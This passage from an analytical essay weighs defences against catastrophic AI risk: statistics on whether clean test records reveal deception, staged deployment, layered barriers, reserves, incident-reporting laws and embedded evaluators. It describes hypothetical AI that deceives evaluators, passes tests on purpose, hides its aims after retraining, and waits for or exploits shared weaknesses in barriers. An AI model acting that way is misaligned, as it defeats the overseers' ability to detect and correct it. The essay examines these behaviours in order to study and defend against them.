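#### Why a good record proves little

Even someone who doubts the whole argument should take seriously its implication that, if an AI might be deceptive, a longer record of good behaviour may not be stronger evidence of safety. The shuttle's 87 safe landings, by contrast, were weak evidence mainly because there were too few of them, so more landings would have given NASA stronger evidence.

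Suppose that, before any testing, people give a new AI a 10 percent chance of being deceptive, so the odds are 1 to 9. A trustworthy AI never misbehaves, and a deceptive one gives itself away on a share *s* of tasks. After *n* tasks without misbehaviour, the odds of deception are

(1/9) · (1 − *s*)^*n*

| How often a deceptive AI gives itself away | Chance of deception after 1,000 clean tasks | After 10,000 clean tasks |
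|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 1,000 | 3.9% | 0.0005% |
| 1 task in 100,000 | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Never | 10% | 10% |

Testing works very well against a careless deceiver but hardly at all against a careful one. In the last row, both kinds of AI would produce the same record, so no number of tasks could distinguish them.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. This is a good reason to do the research. But people could not assume that a deceptive AI would behave the same way whether or not anyone was watching, as they can with an asteroid.

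#### Acting faster than institutions adapt

A separate worry is that defenders may be too slow. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Suppose a laboratory builds a model that can break into hospital computers, criminals get a similar model six months later, and hospitals need 18 months to fix their systems. Even if the hospitals start as soon as the laboratory's model exists, they will be exposed for a year. If AI helps them work three times as fast, they will finish just in time, which is why supporters of resilience want defenders to have powerful AI too.

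Slow organisational change offers little protection here. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for companies to reorganise around a new technology. A misaligned AI would not have to wait either. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their original essay, also pointed out that AI could have gradual effects at first and still turn out to be unlike earlier technologies. It accepted that Kapoor and Narayanan's policies might be right anyway, because an unusually dangerous technology makes strong defences more urgent.

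Some organisations may be changing quickly. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks. But in December 2026 Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky wrote in *Load-Bearing* that AI was rapidly becoming integral to America's critical infrastructure, and that adoption was growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

### What the replies can answer

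Narayanan and Kapoor first reply that no organisation would give an AI control over anything important until it had done well at less critical tasks. If a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. Releasing a model to a few users first works similarly and gives defenders time to prepare.

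Staged deployment is a strong defence against an AI that is careless or takes instructions too literally. It does not answer the objection about deception, because a deceptive AI that was willing to wait would pass the small tests on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI to look for signs of deception. If these methods became reliable enough, they could provide evidence of whether a model that behaves well in tests is being deceptive.

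#### Limits that do not depend on the AI's aims

Restricting what any one system can do is a more promising defence against deception. An AI with no access to a power station's controls cannot shut the station down directly, whatever its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor favour giving each program only the access it needs, and they worry about a single agent controlling almost every consumer device.

Several barriers protect much better than one only if they fail independently. Suppose an AI has to get past three barriers, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only one time in a million. But if the barriers also have a one-in-1,000 chance of a shared weakness, such as a stolen password that opens all three, the risk rises to about one in 1,000. A capable AI might search for such a weakness, or wait until people took one barrier down for repairs.

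People may also remove the limits themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a constant temptation to let AI complete larger tasks end to end, because human checks slow it down. They think the resulting errors will discourage companies from going too far. But Rasmussen's model suggests that each company will relax one defence at a time, with no visible effect until the last one fails.

#### Reserves

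Reserves help with the problem of speed because they exist before anyone needs them. A hospital with backup power, or a city that has rehearsed restarting its electricity grid, does not have to wait for a new law when an attack comes. LawAI, a research institute, made the related argument that governments should keep a broad range of options open because nobody knows what powerful AI will be able to do.

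Reserves could save many lives in an ordinary cyberattack, or if an AI damaged one region's infrastructure. They are much less useful against an AI capable of killing everyone, because it could destroy the reserves or the people who would use them.

#### Warnings from smaller failures

The most important question Lawfare raises about resilience is what happens before the first superhuman AI. If weaker systems fail first in similar ways, people may learn enough to prevent an irreversible failure. The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests were warnings that came early enough for people to act on them.

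An invented example shows how much such warnings could help. In it, AI systems have ten hidden faults, which appear in random order unless engineers find them first. Nine cause accidents that people survive, and one kills everyone. Engineers fix each fault when it appears, and each survivable accident also has a 20 percent chance of revealing the fatal fault. Engineers would then find the fatal fault in time in about 55 percent of cases. If better investigations raised the chance of revealing it to 50 percent per accident, they would succeed in about 80 percent of cases.

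Learning from failure can therefore reduce an irreversible risk substantially, though a remaining 20 percent chance of extinction would be intolerable. The example also assumes that engineers respond to accidents correctly. Developers who retrain a model until its visible misbehaviour stops may have changed its aims, or may only have taught it to hide them. In the second case, the retraining makes the next failure harder to foresee.

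How far society can rely on resilience depends on how likely an irreversible failure is. Narayanan and Kapoor object to estimating this probability, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They prefer policies that people with very different views could accept. This avoids the disagreement for many policies, but not for open releases. Their view supports open releases, while people who fear superintelligence have reason to oppose them. A government deciding whether to allow one is therefore judging the probability, even if it doesn't state a number.

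### Incident reports and evaluators inside AI companies

Some institutions already exercise parts of Hollnagel's four abilities: responding, monitoring, learning and anticipating. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a law passed in 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state.

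Both laws mostly define an incident by the harm it causes. The EU's definition covers deaths, violations of fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. In California, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured, but developers must also report some cases where a model deceives them to get around their controls.

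LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warned that the Act's reporting duty has important limitations and that American state laws may be poorly suited to recent events. It said companies might not have to report incidents like one in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and urged regulators to interpret the Act according to its purpose. The Act also allows European regulators to share what they learn with American ones, which could partly make up for weaker reporting in the United States.

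A reporting threshold based on harm misses many of the events most useful for learning. A rule requiring reports only of serious harm would probably have missed the stuck valve at Davis-Besse that foreshadowed Three Mile Island. Dobbe noted that people avoid reporting systems when the systems are hard to use, when nothing happens after a report, or when they fear that someone will use the information against them. AI companies have an obvious reason to fear this.

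Outside evaluators can notice problems that a company does not recognise or would prefer not to report. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, the nonprofit investigating its test incidents, had access much like its own employees' access. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

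OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has an agreed area of work and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. A short delay may be harmless for a paper on research methods, but it is more serious if the finding concerns a danger that other companies' models will share within a few months.

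These arrangements resemble the safety office that Woods wanted for NASA, and evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may likewise come to share their priorities. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to be there has another reason to avoid conflict. Bank examiners are in a stronger position because they work for a regulator with legal powers over the bank.

Evaluators and incident reports mainly improve monitoring and learning, and evaluators who study unreleased models may help a company anticipate problems. Evaluators and incident reports do less to improve the ability to respond. Publishing a warning can pressure a company to delay a release, but it does not give the evaluator the power to stop one. It also does not help a hospital whose systems are already failing, unless someone there has prepared to work without them.
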